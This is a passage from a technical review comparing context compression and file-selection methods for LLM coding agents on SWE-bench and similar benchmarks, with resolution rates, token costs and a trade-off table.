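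In the second test, LongCodeZip resolved 44.7% of issues when it started from the selector's candidates, slightly more than the selector itself. It resolved only 37.3% when it started from the files in a single answer. On many issues the candidates already fit the budget and needed no cutting, but LongCodeZip also did about as well as the selector on the 177 issues where it had to cut. Its lower score in the main comparison therefore came from missing files that needed editing. Compression itself did no measurable harm as long as most lines stayed whole.

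Asking twice, as the selector does, also turned out to be unnecessary. When Yang and colleagues took a single answer and kept only as many files from the top of its list as the selector did, the resolution rate was 42.7% with GPT-5.6 and 48.3% with Claude, neither significantly different from the selector's result. Showing the files named in either answer raised the GPT-5.6 rate to 47.7% but used 2,300 more tokens. The searches for related code added 3 points, which could be chance.

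The evidence supports having an agent choose a few files, read them whole, and delete only complete lines or blocks if they don't fit. There is much less support for any particular method of choosing the files.

With GPT-5.6, the selector cost 15.1 cents per issue, compared with 9.9 cents for BM25 chunks, because it calls the model several times before writing the patch. SweRank cost 9.5 cents but also used a median of 31 seconds on a data center graphics processor. The general compressors cost about 17 cents because they start with a longer context and then cut it. LongCodeZip and LongLLMLingua also took more than 30 seconds of processor time.

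### Pruning inside a working agent

An agent can reread a file if pruning removed lines it needed, but a model that gets one context and one attempt can't. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested SWE-Pruner inside mini-SWE-agent, where reading and searching files accounted for 76% of all tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the agent reads a file, it can add a question, such as how the program handles authentication. SWE-Pruner then returns only the lines that seem relevant, while an agent that doesn't add a question gets the full text.

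On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, pruning raised the number of resolved issues from 353 to 360 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 277 to 283 with GLM 4.6. Gains this small could easily be luck. The drop in token use is more convincing, at 23% for Claude and 38% for GLM. Wang, Shi and colleagues also report 39% for Claude and don't explain the difference.

They then compared several ways of shortening what the agent reads, using 50 of the tasks:

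| What the agent sees | Issues resolved out of 50 | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 31 | 972,000 |
| Lines kept by SWE-Pruner | 32 | 670,000 |
| Summaries written by the agent's model | 28 | 794,000 |
| Text cut by LongCodeZip | 27 | 889,000 |
| Text cut by LLMLingua-2 | 27 | 856,000 |
| Chunks retrieved with embeddings | 25 | 771,000 |

This is the only comparison here that includes both summaries and retrieved chunks in a working agent, but the three-issue difference between them is far too small to show which is better.

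SWE-Pruner looks better here than in Yang and colleagues' test, where it trailed the selector by 2 points with GPT-5.6 and 7.3 with Claude, probably because this agent could ask for the full text before editing. In the single-attempt test, the gaps that SWE-Pruner left in files kept some patches from applying, and only 73.7% of Claude's patches applied.

The results also depend on the type of task. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested the compressors on completing code and on answering questions about it, using a small Qwen model. When the target was at least fourfold compression, the model was much worse at completing code with every method than with the full context. Most methods slightly improved its answers to questions, which can paraphrase the code and so aren't harmed by a missing comma.

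### Compression around a known fault

Jia and colleagues seem to contradict Yang and colleagues more directly. They tested three of the same compressors on SWE-bench Verified, along with SWEzze, the one they had trained on the smallest sets of code that still allowed a fix. The table shows how many of the 500 issues three models resolved with each:

| Supporting code | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GPT-5.2 |
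|---|---|---|---|
| None | 231 | 193 | 262 |
| Everything retrieved | 239 | 200 | 266 |
| Cut by LLMLingua-2 | 245 | 193 | 272 |
| Cut by SWE-Pruner | 233 | 192 | 270 |
| Cut by LongCodeZip | 238 | 199 | 284 |
| Cut by SWEzze | 261 | 210 | 289 |

LLMLingua-2, which did so badly with GPT-5.6, did slightly better than no compression with two of these models. This is probably mainly because the model received the suspected fault location in every row and the compressors cut only the supporting code around it, so they had little opportunity to damage the lines that a patch must quote. The supporting code also made little difference, since the first two rows show that removing all of it reduced the number of resolved issues by only four to eight.

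The token budgets weren't equal. For GPT-5.2, LLMLingua-2 cut the supporting code to about a third of its length, SWEzze to less than a sixth, and SWE-Pruner to less than a twentieth. SWEzze and SWE-Pruner use the same base model, so the gap in their results may come from their training, these different lengths, or both.

The two studies agree on the cause of failures. Jia and colleagues examined 30 issues that GPT-5.2 resolved with the uncompressed code but not with a compressed version. They attributed 17 of the failures to broken syntax, eight to poor choices between similar pieces of code, and five to distracting code that the compressor had kept. In their timings, LLMLingua-2 and SWE-Pruner took about a second per issue, SWEzze took six seconds and LongCodeZip took 24.

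### A study in which compression beat the full context

*On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached the most favorable conclusion about compression. It tested eight methods with small Qwen2.5 models on 100 Python and 100 Java examples of code completion and generation.

Token pruning did badly here as well. On Python code completion, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 25.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text, when LLMLingua pruned the repository code. It scored 27.6 with no repository code and 31.8 with all of it. The researchers explain that indentation is easy for a language model to predict, so the pruner tends to remove it, even though it determines what Python code means. Java, which marks blocks with braces, suffered less. The pruner also tends to remove imports, which are predictable too.

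The favorable result concerns a different technique, which turns the code into a short series of vectors that the model receives instead of text. With the 7-billion-parameter model, one version scored 41.3 BLEU on Python completion, compared with 32.2 for the full code. Feng and colleagues conclude that the vectors filter out irrelevant code.

Another possible explanation, suggested by their data, is that the model learned from the vectors what the benchmark's answers look like. They trained the part that produces the vectors on more than 10,000 examples from the same benchmark, but gave the model that read the full code no such training. In tests with the smaller model, making the vectors 32 times more compact hardly changed the results, even though the vectors then preserved very little of the exact code. A better comparison would give the full-code version the same training.

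The study doesn't show whether any of this would help an agent, because the researchers scored similarity to the original code and ran no tests. Most developers couldn't use the vectors with a commercial model, since its provider would have to accept them as input.

### Trade-offs between the three methods

None of these studies directly compares module summaries, key classes and retrieved chunks. The table below combines their results with those from earlier sections. "Tested" means an experiment or measurement supports the entry, and "reasoned" means the entry follows from how the method works or from a worked example.

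| | Module summaries | Key classes | Retrieved chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves | The purpose of each file, in words that can match a bug report (tested) | The exact code of a few classes (tested) | The exact text of matching passages (tested) |
| Loses | Exact lines and most details of behavior (tested) | Code outside those classes, including plain functions (reasoned) | Needed code that doesn't resemble the query (tested) |
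| Cost to prepare | One model call per file, or $1.47 for three summaries of each of 654 files (tested) | Parsing and ranking, without model calls (reasoned) | A keyword index, or an embedding of every chunk (reasoned) |
| Cost per use | About 500 tokens for 20 files (reasoned) | About 4,000 tokens for ten classes in full, or 750 as signatures (reasoned) | About 4,000 tokens for four chunks, plus the search (reasoned) |

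The entries on summaries are based on Caumartin and colleagues' searches with real bug reports and on Sam-Bodden's questions about class behavior. Sam-Bodden's questions also support the entry on what key classes preserve, but in that test the model was always given the class it was asked about. Nobody has tested how often a fixed ranking would include the right class. The entries on what chunks preserve and lose come from Yang and colleagues, who retrieved code, so these entries may not apply to documentation.

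Summaries and key classes take up tokens in every call, but chunks do so only after the agent retrieves them. A program can store embeddings between tasks to avoid recomputing them. *SweRank+* (2025), the successor to SweRank, does this for every function.

The closest comparison to a direct test covers at most two of the three methods. Yang and colleagues tested chunks, but not summaries or a fixed list of classes. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested summaries and chunks, but the summaries described files the agent had already chosen to open. RepoMaster uses all three methods, but its developers never tested them separately. A direct test would give one agent the same number of tokens from each method on the same issues, and include tasks that require using a repository as well as repairing one.
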